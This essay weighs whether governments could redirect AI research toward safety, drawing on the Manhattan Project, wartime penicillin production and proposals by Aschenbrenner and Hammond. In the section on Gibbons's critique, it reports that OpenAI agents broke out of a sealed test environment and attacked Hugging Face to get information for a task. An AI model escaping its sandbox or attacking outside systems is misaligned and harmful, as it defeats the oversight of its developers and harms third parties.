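# Can states redirect AI research toward safety? Evidence from past mobilisations and the effect on AI races

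## The argument for mobilising research toward AI safety

AI safety is research and engineering meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The field is small compared with the AI industry, where companies devote most of their staff and computing power to making systems more capable, and far less to testing them, securing them or getting them to do what their makers intend. Several writers have proposed that once AI becomes dangerous enough, governments should order, pay or press researchers and firms to work on safety instead. Some think China's government could do this better than any democracy, while others want the US government to do it.

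Governments have quickly redirected researchers before. The United States did so to build the atomic bomb and, together with Britain, to mass-produce penicillin. China has run state research campaigns since the 1950s, the Soviet Union turned to reactor safety after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and much of the world turned to COVID-19 research in 2020. None of these cases closely matches AI, but they are the nearest thing to evidence on whether such a shift works, how good the hurried research is, and how rivals respond.

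### Terms

*Mobilisation* means a state's use of orders, money or legal pressure to move researchers and firms onto a task it has chosen, faster than they would move on their own. Encouragement alone does not count. In May 2026, for example, Singapore hosted a scientific meeting meant to drive investment in safety research so that it "keeps pace" with AI's capabilities, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Such a meeting may persuade funders, but it obliges nobody to change what they work on.

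A *centralised state* is one where a single authority can direct firms, funders and research institutes with few legal or political checks. Centralisation is a matter of degree, and the same country can be more centralised in wartime than in peacetime. The firms that matter most here are the *frontier developers*, the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models of their day.

*Safety work* includes testing, security and *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The focus of this work changes fast. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that research into how models work internally fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. The combined share of papers on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 to 60 per cent, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell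 from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent. These shares are rough because some years in the count have fewer than 50 papers. Even so, if a ministry had drawn up a list of safety projects in 2020, much of it would have been out of date by 2025.

The *critical period* is the span of months or a few years when dangerous AI is close but safety work can still change the outcome. A *capability race* is a contest between developers or states to build more powerful AI first. The *safety race* is between the growth of AI capability and the growth of the means to make it safe. It takes place among rivals who may lose speed by spending on safety. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in an interview that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Some people also use "safety race" for states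 competing to lead in AI safety.

### The four premises

The case for mobilisation needs four things to be true:

1. Governments will recognise the danger in time.
2. The state can move people, computing power and firms quickly.
3. The effort it moves will produce safety results that developers can use.
4. Rivals will not cancel the gain.

If each of the four premises independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent. This calculation is too crude, because the premises can be partly true (a state that moves researchers slowly still gets some safety work from them), but it shows how much must be true for the argument to hold.

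*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which top scientists take AI risk seriously only when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work) is months or a few years away. A crash project then begins, with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The post presents this as a scenario to plan for and does not claim that it is likely or desirable.

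Signs of recognition multiplied in the United States during 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that leaders and staff of competing developers had asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention over the following days. A month later the government's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked for an incident reporting system, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain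 ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). These events make the first premise more plausible than it was a few years ago, although commissioning a report is a much smaller step than moving researchers.

The second premise applies to computing power as well as researchers. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research under a new "Superalignment" team, but it dissolved the team within a year, as a Bloomberg columnist recounts in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Advocates of mobilisation can argue from this episode that a company under commercial pressure can take back such a promise, and that a government with the right powers could hold the company to it.

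Computing power may also come to matter more than staff. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies expect to hand safety work over to AI systems once those systems can improve themselves. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that they can trust more than themselves. If he succeeds, a state that controls data centres could multiply safety work without retraining many scientists. It would still need people to judge whether the automated results were sound, and people who can do that are already scarce.

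The third premise is probably the hardest to defend. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* contains a sceptical estimate that even 40 highly motivated and well-funded top scientists would be unlikely to solve the problem in a few years, because the field has no agreed road map and adding people does not speed up conceptual progress much. Money would not help if the recruits disagreed about what the problem was. On this view, before any mobilisation, researchers must first make the danger clear enough that leading scientists will join, and narrow the possible approaches enough that a large team can develop one of them. One reader replied that the theory of the atomic bomb was considerably more developed when its project began. Safety research has become more experimental since the post was written in the early 2020s, which weakens the point about conceptual work but does not refute it.

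*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the American position by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold lead over China in computing power. The estimate concerns the rules that safety advocates ask for, so it is of little use for judging a mobilisation that takes thousands of engineers off capability work, which could slow progress far more. Formal models of races are better suited to that question.

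### The case for a centralised state

One version of the argument favours China because of how the two countries regulate. American firms can generally do anything the government hasn't banned, whereas Chinese firms know that the government may close them down or jail their managers for something no rule clearly forbade. On this view, if dangerous AI is only a few years off, Washington is unlikely to intervene meaningfully, while Beijing can act at once without worrying about profits. People who make this argument on AI risk forums tend to warn that a party that censors mild criticism in peacetime is a poor guardian for a very powerful technology, even if its engineers solve alignment.

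This argument is about power and supports only the second premise. A government that can shut down a laboratory overnight may not want to, or may use the same power to demand faster progress. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, goes a little further and rates China's governing class as clearly more intelligent than America's, but only in passing.

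In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) writes that if China came to lead in AI, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would probably have brought the country's developers under state control by then. OscarD thinks this could reduce racing between Chinese projects and leave more room for safety work, but calls the effect relatively weak and says that centralisation creates problems of its own.

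OscarD gives more weight to two other considerations. OscarD's impression is that far fewer people in China deeply understand the risk from misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). OscarD also argues that, because the United States is ahead, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly, whereas a large American lead could allow time for safety work if the Americans chose to use it that way. OscarD concludes that a Chinese lead would significantly harm the chances of solving alignment in time. The benefit OscarD concedes also falls short of mobilisation, because ending competition between domestic firms removes one reason to neglect safety but does not assign anyone to work on it.

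### Proposals for democracies

The four premises don't require an authoritarian government, and the best-known proposals for a crash programme are American. In 2023, Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* called for an "Operation Warp Speed" for alignment, after the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. He argued that people fought over how much to lock down during the pandemic, when a vaccine would let them have both safety and normal life. He saw the same false choice between halting AI and letting it develop unchecked. He proposed billion-dollar efforts to recruit the world's best machine learning researchers to work on alignment, while independent auditors tested new models and developers promised not to release any that failed.

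Aschenbrenner also opposed a six-month pause at that point. He thought alignment research was going too badly for extra time to be worth much, and that the means of slowing AI down might work only once. He therefore preferred to build up the research first and save any pause for a later "crunch time". He and the sceptics disagree partly about what kind of problem alignment is. A crash programme makes sense if alignment is a machine learning problem that can be solved through experiments, because outsiders with the right skills could then help quickly. Most of them would have little to contribute if the problem is mainly conceptual.

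However, he did not want the state to run the programme. He thought a large private effort could do the work without relying on a dysfunctional government. His view therefore supports concentrated effort, but not mobilisation as defined above. He also insisted that the United States must beat China, which is hard to reconcile with any hope that rivals will stay calm.

*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), which Samuel Hammond wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, proposes a far larger role for the government. Hammond's project would have five functions. It would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. It would speed up the construction of government-owned data centres with the highest security and no connection to outside networks. It would compel the companies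 to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities. It would provide testbeds for academics and other outside scientists to study how large models work internally. It would also give the government a cloud platform on which to train models for its own needs.

The compulsion would apply mainly to the most dangerous work. Hammond sorts research into three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Green covers almost all existing commercial products, which companies could keep developing undisturbed. Orange covers models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the leading system of the time. Their developers would have to disclose plans, accept audits and keep the trained models closed. Red covers the largest training runs, which could take place only in the government's own data centres.

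Hammond thought the cost was modest. By the estimate he used, GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train, while the original Manhattan Project had cost about $24 billion in today's money. That comparison is now out of date, because the Singapore AI Safety Institute expects AI investment in 2026 to exceed the annual output of a top-30 national economy, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. A government with $24 billion can no longer outspend the industry, so its power to give orders now matters more than its budget.

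Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than private firms could justify commercially, in order to learn how they fail before the market produced them. He admitted that this carried some risk of leaping straight to superintelligence, but preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions. But a foreign government would see the United States building the most powerful AI in the world in secret facilities, and might not care that the purpose was safety.

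### How many people there are to move

In his 2023 proposal, Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world, compared with perhaps 100,000 researchers in machine learning as a whole. According to Transformer, about 600 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risks by 2025. Such estimates usually start from self-described safety organisations, so they tend to miss university researchers and many Chinese groups.

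The best public count of safety staff at the frontier developers dates from March 2026. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mint, it found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3 per cent. The count was generous in including security work, temporary fellows and people who protect users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the result too low, and Anthropic said that the 119 people credited to it materially understated its effort, but none of the three supplied a better number. The 373 and the 600 can't be added together because they overlap and measure different things.

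Much of the appeal of mobilisation comes from these figures. If a government moved a tenth of the other employees at those four companies onto safety, the safety staff would grow from 373 to more than 1,400, nearly four times as many. But many of the 11,000 are not researchers, and a good engineer of chips or training software may be a beginner at alignment.

### Three objections

Critics object that researchers rushed by a government into an unfamiliar subject may do poor work, and that a faulty safety test can do more harm than no test if developers rely on it. They also point to the secrecy of state projects, which keeps outside scientists from finding mistakes and the public from learning of dangers. Finally, they argue that mobilisation provokes competition, because a rival that cannot tell a safety programme from a weapons programme may speed up its own work on capability.

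## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, run with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Hammond named his AI proposal after it, and supporters of other crash programmes often cite it as proof of how fast a determined government can move. It is an awkward precedent for safety because the US government mobilised scientists to build a dangerous technology, and only a few of them worked on keeping it safe. Still, those few worked under the same hurry and secrecy that critics expect of a state project on AI.

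### A slow start

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. The letter warned that uranium could lead to an extremely powerful new type of bomb, and that Germany might already be working on one. For the next two years, officials delayed or cut even small payments to the physicists and set up one review committee after another.

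Vannevar Bush, the engineer who came to oversee the government's war research, had reasons for caution. Fission was so new that he had no independent experts to consult, and the physicists who called the bomb urgent also wanted him to fund their own projects. In 1941 he added engineers to the reviews, hoping for realistic estimates, but they refused to guess how long a bomb would take or what it would cost. The physicist Arthur Compton then suggested three to five years and hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected. His time estimate was about right, but the bomb cost far more than he suggested. An official who hears from AI researchers that a danger is close will be in much the same position, since the people who understand the danger best also tend to want money to work on it.

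### The Army and its contractors

The Army took over the project in the summer of 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge that September. The first test followed in July 1945, less than three years later. The Army built, guarded and supplied secret towns, and CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that this created the conditions in which scientists could succeed. Private firms did most of the industrial work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the main plants that separated uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, from the much more common uranium-238. The laboratory at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, where Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bomb, was small by comparison.

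*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay by Martin and Halina, puts the project's cost at $2 billion in the money of the time. In its peak year the project took about 0.4 per cent of American economic output. The same share today would be more than $100 billion a year, so Hammond's conversion into today's money understates how much the country gave up. Historians usually put the peak workforce at about 125,000 people, most of them in construction or in the plants.

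The government recruited its leading scientists largely by persuasion. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled that Robert Wilson, a colleague at Princeton, invited him to join a secret project to separate uranium. Feynman, then a graduate student, refused and returned to his thesis. About three minutes later, the thought of Hitler getting the bomb first changed his mind, and by four o'clock that afternoon he was working on the problem. The experimenters around him stopped their own research and pooled their equipment. After a committee of senior physicists chose a different separation method, Wilson's team prepared to move to Los Alamos. While they waited, Wilson sent Feynman to Chicago to learn what the research groups there knew.

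This is good evidence for the second premise of the case for mobilisation, that a state can move people quickly. It also shows that much of the speed came from a shared fear. Martin and Halina add that refugees from Central Europe had given the United States an unusual concentration of nuclear physicists, and that the war made nearly all the relevant experts available. A government that wanted AI researchers to change subject in peacetime would have to compete with their employers, and many of the researchers might not agree that the danger was real.

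### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once. By one account, Compton told Oppenheimer that all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of this happening. Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a physicist who was good at such calculations.

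The calculation compares two rates. Fusion can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses energy. The nuclei pass much of their energy to electrons, the electrons give it off as radiation, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent. The physicists defined a safety factor:

*safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production*

As long as this number stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

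Where they had no measurements, they chose the most dangerous assumption they could defend. For example, they assumed that the effective target area in a collision between nitrogen nuclei was about two barns, the unit physicists use for such areas. Experiments in which neutrons struck nitrogen had given peaks of only about an eighth of a barn. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, but only bombs much larger than those under consideration could heat enough air to the temperatures at which it became worryingly small. In a large heated volume, collisions between light and hot electrons would also drain away more energy.

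Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument against atmospheric ignition in a secret report of 1946. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* notes that physicists already knew ignition to be impossible by the time of the first test, Trinity, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it. Bethe said in a 1991 interview, which the Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes, that Konopinski's work had settled the question. In the 1946 report, the three physicists were more guarded, calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and its experimental basis weak. They also warned that a reaction which stopped within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale.

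This was high-quality safety research done inside a hurried military project, which is evidence that such projects can produce it. But the physicists had two advantages. They knew the relevant laws well enough to tell which assumptions were pessimistic, whereas AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the worst that a new model could do. The physicists also had only one question to answer, after which the project could carry on as before. Because of secrecy, only people on the project could check the work, and Teller, who raised the danger and helped to dismiss it, was also the strongest advocate of a much larger bomb.

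### Health and accidents

Compton's laboratory in Chicago set up a health division in 1942 to study radiation and set limits on exposure. The physician Stafford Warren ran medical work for the whole project, and Louis Hempelmann led the health group at Los Alamos. Before the Trinity test, Hempelmann's colleague James Nolan travelled to Oak Ridge to warn Groves about radioactive fallout. The doctors had access to Groves, who ran the project, but could only advise him.

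Most of the dangers in the plants were those of heavy industry. The blog post *Uranium is toxic as well as radioactive* quotes an insider's account that reports eight fatal accidents in operations at the electromagnetic separation plant up to December 1946. The plant used enormous amounts of electricity, and five people were electrocuted. The others died from gas, burns and a fall.

The two best-known deaths happened at Los Alamos. On 21 August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium. He dropped one onto the pile, the reaction started, and he died of radiation sickness 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same plutonium. He was using the blade of a screwdriver to keep two half-shells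 of beryllium apart when it slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing these experiments by hand and ran them by remote control.

Both men needed equipment that would fail safely when a hand slipped. Better information would not have saved them, because they already understood the physics thoroughly. The war cannot explain the risks they took, because Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin died in peacetime. Habits formed in the wartime rush outlasted the war, and the laboratory changed its methods only after the second death.

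### Compartmentalisation at Oak Ridge

Groves relied on *compartmentalisation*, giving each worker only the information needed for their own task, to limit what a spy could learn. At Oak Ridge, the senior staff knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and those below them did not know what the work was for. Feynman gave the fullest available account of what followed. He told it long after the war as a comic story with himself as the hero, so the details are open to some doubt, but the National Park Service also records that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge.

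The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the danger by accident. Los Alamos had sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, and the plant kept getting the measurements wrong. Segrè insisted on going to see why. The Army objected that information about Los Alamos should stay at Los Alamos, but eventually let him go. Inside the plant he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they meant to handle the purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

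Army officers had considered the risk of an accidental chain reaction. They knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had worked out that the plant would never hold that much. But they did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman estimated that in water, less than a tenth of that amount, and perhaps a hundredth, could start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, though the uranium would not explode like a bomb.

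Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where material would collect. At Los Alamos, one group calculated how much material could safely come together in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder. The colleague who was meant to deliver the results fell ill, so Feynman went instead. He found the plant more dangerous than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall, which neutrons could pass through.

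The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the plant's solutions and to keep the boxes further apart. The local colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules and leave out the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood the reasons. He then said, as Oppenheimer had told him to if he met a refusal, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

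Feynman then explained neutrons to the engineers. They set up small groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plants. A few months later they showed him plans for a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve could cause an accumulation. Feynman, who could not read the drawings, pointed at a symbol to find out whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and found that he had happened to point to a fault.

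Any secret project that handles something dangerous could repeat this mistake. Workers who know only the rules cannot recognise a danger that the rules leave out, such as boxes on the far side of a wall, so nobody at Oak Ridge could have reported the hazard. In a closed government AI project, the people who run the computers might likewise not know what a model had done in tests elsewhere. The Army corrected the mistake because Oppenheimer had enough standing to threaten to refuse responsibility, and the colonel had the authority to change the policy on the spot. A safety team without such backing would probably have left after handing over the rules.

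Secrecy also slowed the scientific work. Feynman took over a group of young Army engineers who ran calculating machines and had no idea what their numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, and they solved nine in the next three months. Knowing the purpose of the work cannot explain all of the speedup, because the group also had a new leader and learned to run several problems at once. But Feynman was sure that this knowledge mattered most, and the engineers then invented several of the methods they used.

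Meanwhile, the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Keeping Oak Ridge engineers in ignorance did nothing to stop him, because he had full access to the design work.

### After Germany dropped out of the race

Fear of a German bomb had brought many of the scientists into the project. According to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up on building one by 1942, largely for logistical reasons, but the Americans did not know this when the Army took over the project that year. Groves later sent an intelligence unit, the Alsos mission, to follow the Allied armies into Europe and find out how far Germany had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

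Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave around that time. He wrote in 1985 that once it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. The work did not slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

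Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June, a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck wrote the Franck Report. According to Martin and Halina, it warned that military use would lead to an arms race, more international tension and a loss of American moral authority, and that international control would be difficult. In July, 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition asking President Harry Truman to decide personally whether to use the bomb, and to use it only if Japan had refused to surrender. Neither document changed the plan. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, had already advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

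The project could change its methods quickly. It dropped Wilson's separation technique within months, and in 1944 it reorganised Los Alamos after finding that the simpler of its two bomb designs would not work with plutonium. But its leaders did not reconsider whether to build the bomb when the original reason for it disappeared. People who had given years to the work wanted to finish it, and the government wanted a result from the $2 billion it had spent.

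Momentum is only part of the explanation. The United States was still at war with Japan, and its leaders had never promised to use the bomb only against Germany, so they still saw a purpose in the project. We therefore cannot infer from this case whether they would have stopped in peacetime. But the scientists' reason for joining did not limit what the government did with their work. Researchers who join a state AI project to improve safety should expect the same unless the law or the project's founding terms limit how their work is used, particularly if the project builds very powerful models to study them, as Hammond proposes.

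### The "known principles" objection

Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, argued against calls for a crash programme to build AGI in a 2019 essay. They say the hard science was done before the Manhattan Project. By 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, including the basic account of fission, and the remaining work was mostly engineering. Feynman also recalled the work at Los Alamos as mostly engineering. Martin and Halina write that a crash programme is a much riskier investment when the principles are unknown or still changing.

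They add that the task was clear. The physicists knew that enough uranium-235 in a small enough space would explode, so they had to work out how to obtain it and how to bring it together. The Trinity test showed that they had succeeded. By contrast, researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI.

The objection applies more strongly to alignment than to AGI. Companies have made AI more capable for years by using more computing power and data, without a full theory of intelligence. An alignment project would have no equivalent of the Trinity test, because a model that behaves well in every test might still behave differently once it has more power, so a government in a hurry could easily declare success too early.

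One reply is that the principles look better known in hindsight than they did at the time. When Groves took over in September 1942, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi's team did so in Chicago that December. The engineers on Bush's committee had refused to make estimates because they knew so little. The project coped by paying for several methods of separating uranium at once and dropping those that fell behind. A government could fund rival approaches to alignment in the same way. However, the physicists could compare their methods by weighing the uranium each one produced, and alignment researchers have no measure that good.

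A stronger reply is that much safety work is already engineering. Nobody needs a theory of intelligence to protect a model from thieves, build a more secure test environment or check whether a model will help someone make a weapon. On this view, the objection helps a government decide what to mobilise people for. The government could expect results from a crash programme in security and testing, but should treat spending on the deeper problem of alignment as a gamble.

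*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) argues that the cost of a given advance falls exponentially, so that a goal passes from impossible to inevitable, and that the Manhattan Project started just as the bomb came within reach. If the cost of solving a problem halves every two years, a government that starts six years early pays eight times as much. This favours waiting until a field is ready, but a government that waits for alignment research to mature may miss the critical period. Meanwhile, it could fund the cheaper basic research that would make a later crash programme worthwhile. Physicists did this kind of research in the 1930s, though they were not planning for a bomb programme.

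In 2019 Martin and Halina could say that no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's funding and that concern about AI fell short of wartime fear. Both investment and concern have grown enormously since then, so these two points are now weaker. Their points about principles and clear goals do not depend on funding or fear and remain the more serious ones.

### Gibbons's critique of the nuclear analogy

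American officials still compare AI development to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a congressional commission called for an AGI programme modelled on it, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in September on the defence website War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) examines where such comparisons mislead.

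Gibbons begins with who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might later harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. Company heads answer to investors, and Gibbons sees few consequences for them when they break their public promises. She concludes that only oversight and rules that bind every company would be enough.

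She then discusses "surety", the US military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armed forces guard the weapons and build systems to prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by spreading their models widely. Gibbons points to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. She wants stricter test environments, and suggests that governments may also need to delay the release of more capable models and limit AI systems' ability to improve themselves. LaRoche and Panda (2026) likewise argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

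Gibbons's contrast fits today's nuclear arsenal better than the project that created it. In the 1940s the secrets of the bomb were kept in wooden filing cabinets, and Feynman could pull papers out without opening the lock. The plant at Oak Ridge came close to a fatal chain reaction. The democratic checks she lists were also weak. Few members of Congress knew what they were paying for, and Truman, the vice-president, did not learn what the project was until after Roosevelt died in April 1945. If a government took over AI development in the same way, elected leaders would make the decisions instead of company heads, but most of the people meant to hold those leaders to account might not know there was anything to ask about.

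## Penicillin in the Second World War

Penicillin, a drug that kills bacteria, comes from a mould. Alexander Fleming noticed its effect in London in 1928, and about ten years later a team at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified it. In 1941 nobody could make enough for a proper clinical trial. By the middle of 1945 American companies were making enough to treat more than half a million patients a month. The US government brought this about mostly by persuading, helping and paying the companies, without taking them over. Private companies also build most advanced AI, so the penicillin effort is a closer parallel than the atomic bomb project to the problem a democracy would face in redirecting AI research.

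### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency that Vannevar Bush directed, did much of the persuading. It grew out of a committee for weapons research that President Roosevelt approved in June 1940. A year later he added a Committee on Medical Research, with pharmacologist A. N. Richards as chairman.

Bush's committee decided at its first meeting to pay outside laboratories instead of building its own. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call this radical because the federal government had funded hardly any outside research except in agriculture. The yearly budget rose from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $142.5 million in 1942–43. By mid-1946 OSRD had spent more than $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on more than 2,500 contracts, about 570 of them for medicine.

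Each contract specified a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. Contracts typically ran for about six months, on the understanding that OSRD would renew them if the work went well. Officials could review a proposal within a week, and scientists usually began work after receiving a letter of intent, weeks or months before the contract was signed. OSRD also paid overheads, which was new, so a chemist could do war work in his own laboratory, with his own assistants and equipment. Radar was the main exception. Because its parts had to work together, OSRD gathered nearly 4,000 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research had involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists.

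Patents caused more trouble. Several companies refused to sign the first contracts, which let the government decide who would own any invention. The government wanted their best staff at cost, and the companies feared losing the right to use inventions that rested on years of their own work. After long negotiations, OSRD gave companies the first right to patent and kept a free licence for military use, though it had wanted one for all government purposes. It still claimed ownership where it had paid for much of the equipment and staff, and in medicine, where doctors disapproved of patents.

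Much of the evidence on how well this worked comes from OSRD's own officials. Gross and Sampat warn that these officials had their own policies to promote.

### How the companies came round

British drug companies could not take on mass production during the German bombing, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States in July 1941. They took the problem to an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, whose staff had long experience of growing moulds. The Oxford team had grown its mould only on the surface of a broth, which limited output (Short, 2021, *Antibacterial Warfare*). The Peoria staff grew it throughout a deep tank of liquid and improved the broth. To find more productive strains, they tested moulds from cheese factories, from kitchens and from soil that Army pilots had collected around the world. The best one came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria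 market, according to MIT Technology Review.

Richards promised Florey his help that August and began to approach American drug companies. Most were reluctant. Yields were low and costs were rising, and a company that built fermentation plants could lose its money if chemists soon learned to make the drug artificially. Nobody could patent the penicillin molecule, only ways of producing it. In Short's account, the companies became much less reluctant in December 1941, when Peoria released data on how much its deep tanks could yield. Merck committed first, and Squibb, Pfizer and Abbott followed, using their own money. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in the same month, so the data may have mattered less than Short suggests.

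At the end of 1942 there was still only enough penicillin to treat about 100 patients. The companies agreed to hand their whole supply to Richards's committee. Selected hospitals then received it free in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. In early 1943 doctors at an Army hospital in Utah gave penicillin to wounded soldiers whose bone infections had not responded to sulfa drugs, the standard treatment. The results convinced the Army that it needed penicillin in large quantities.

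The War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, took charge of expanding production in 1943. It chose 21 companies from more than 175, according to the Bangladesh Post's *Penicillin, WWII and commercial production* (2019), and gave them priority for building materials. Swann's *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (1983) records that thirteen companies paid for their own plants, four had full government support and two combined private and government money. Pfizer had a head start because it had made citric acid in deep tanks since 1923. Its penicillin plant opened on 1 March 1944 with fourteen tanks of 7,500 gallons each. The Good Science Project credits this plant with most of the penicillin that Allied troops took ashore on D-Day, three months later.

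Historians usually put American penicillin output at about 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and 6,800 billion in 1945. A unit is a small fixed amount of antibacterial strength, and doctors needed roughly a million units per patient. TIME's *Science* section reported in mid-1944 that the plants had made 100 billion units in May, 250 times as much as a year earlier. Gross and Sampat put output at nearly 650 billion units in June 1945, by which time the cost of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 to less than $1. Better moulds and methods made much of this possible. Sampat's *Intellectual Property Rights and Pharmaceuticals* (2015) reports that the yield from each millilitre of broth rose from 4 units in 1941 to 900 in 1944.

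Germany, a dictatorship with a very strong chemical industry, did far worse. Chemists at the Hoechst works began on penicillin in 1942, but in June 1944 they could make only enough to dust onto shallow wounds. Short mainly attributes this to Germany's long commitment to sulfa drugs, which German chemists had invented. Bombing and shortages must also have hurt production, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the political system. But the Nazi government's power over companies did little to advance penicillin while its experts preferred another drug.

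### Sharing between competitors

Companies that pooled their methods risked prosecution under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. OSRD negotiated waivers to protect them. Swann found two dates for when the companies became safe from prosecution. A Federal Trade Commission history gives 7 December 1943, when the head of the War Production Board signed a proposal for collaboration and so, presumably, accepted responsibility for it. Other historians say the companies remained liable until 21 June 1944, but add that the law never seriously threatened the penicillin work.

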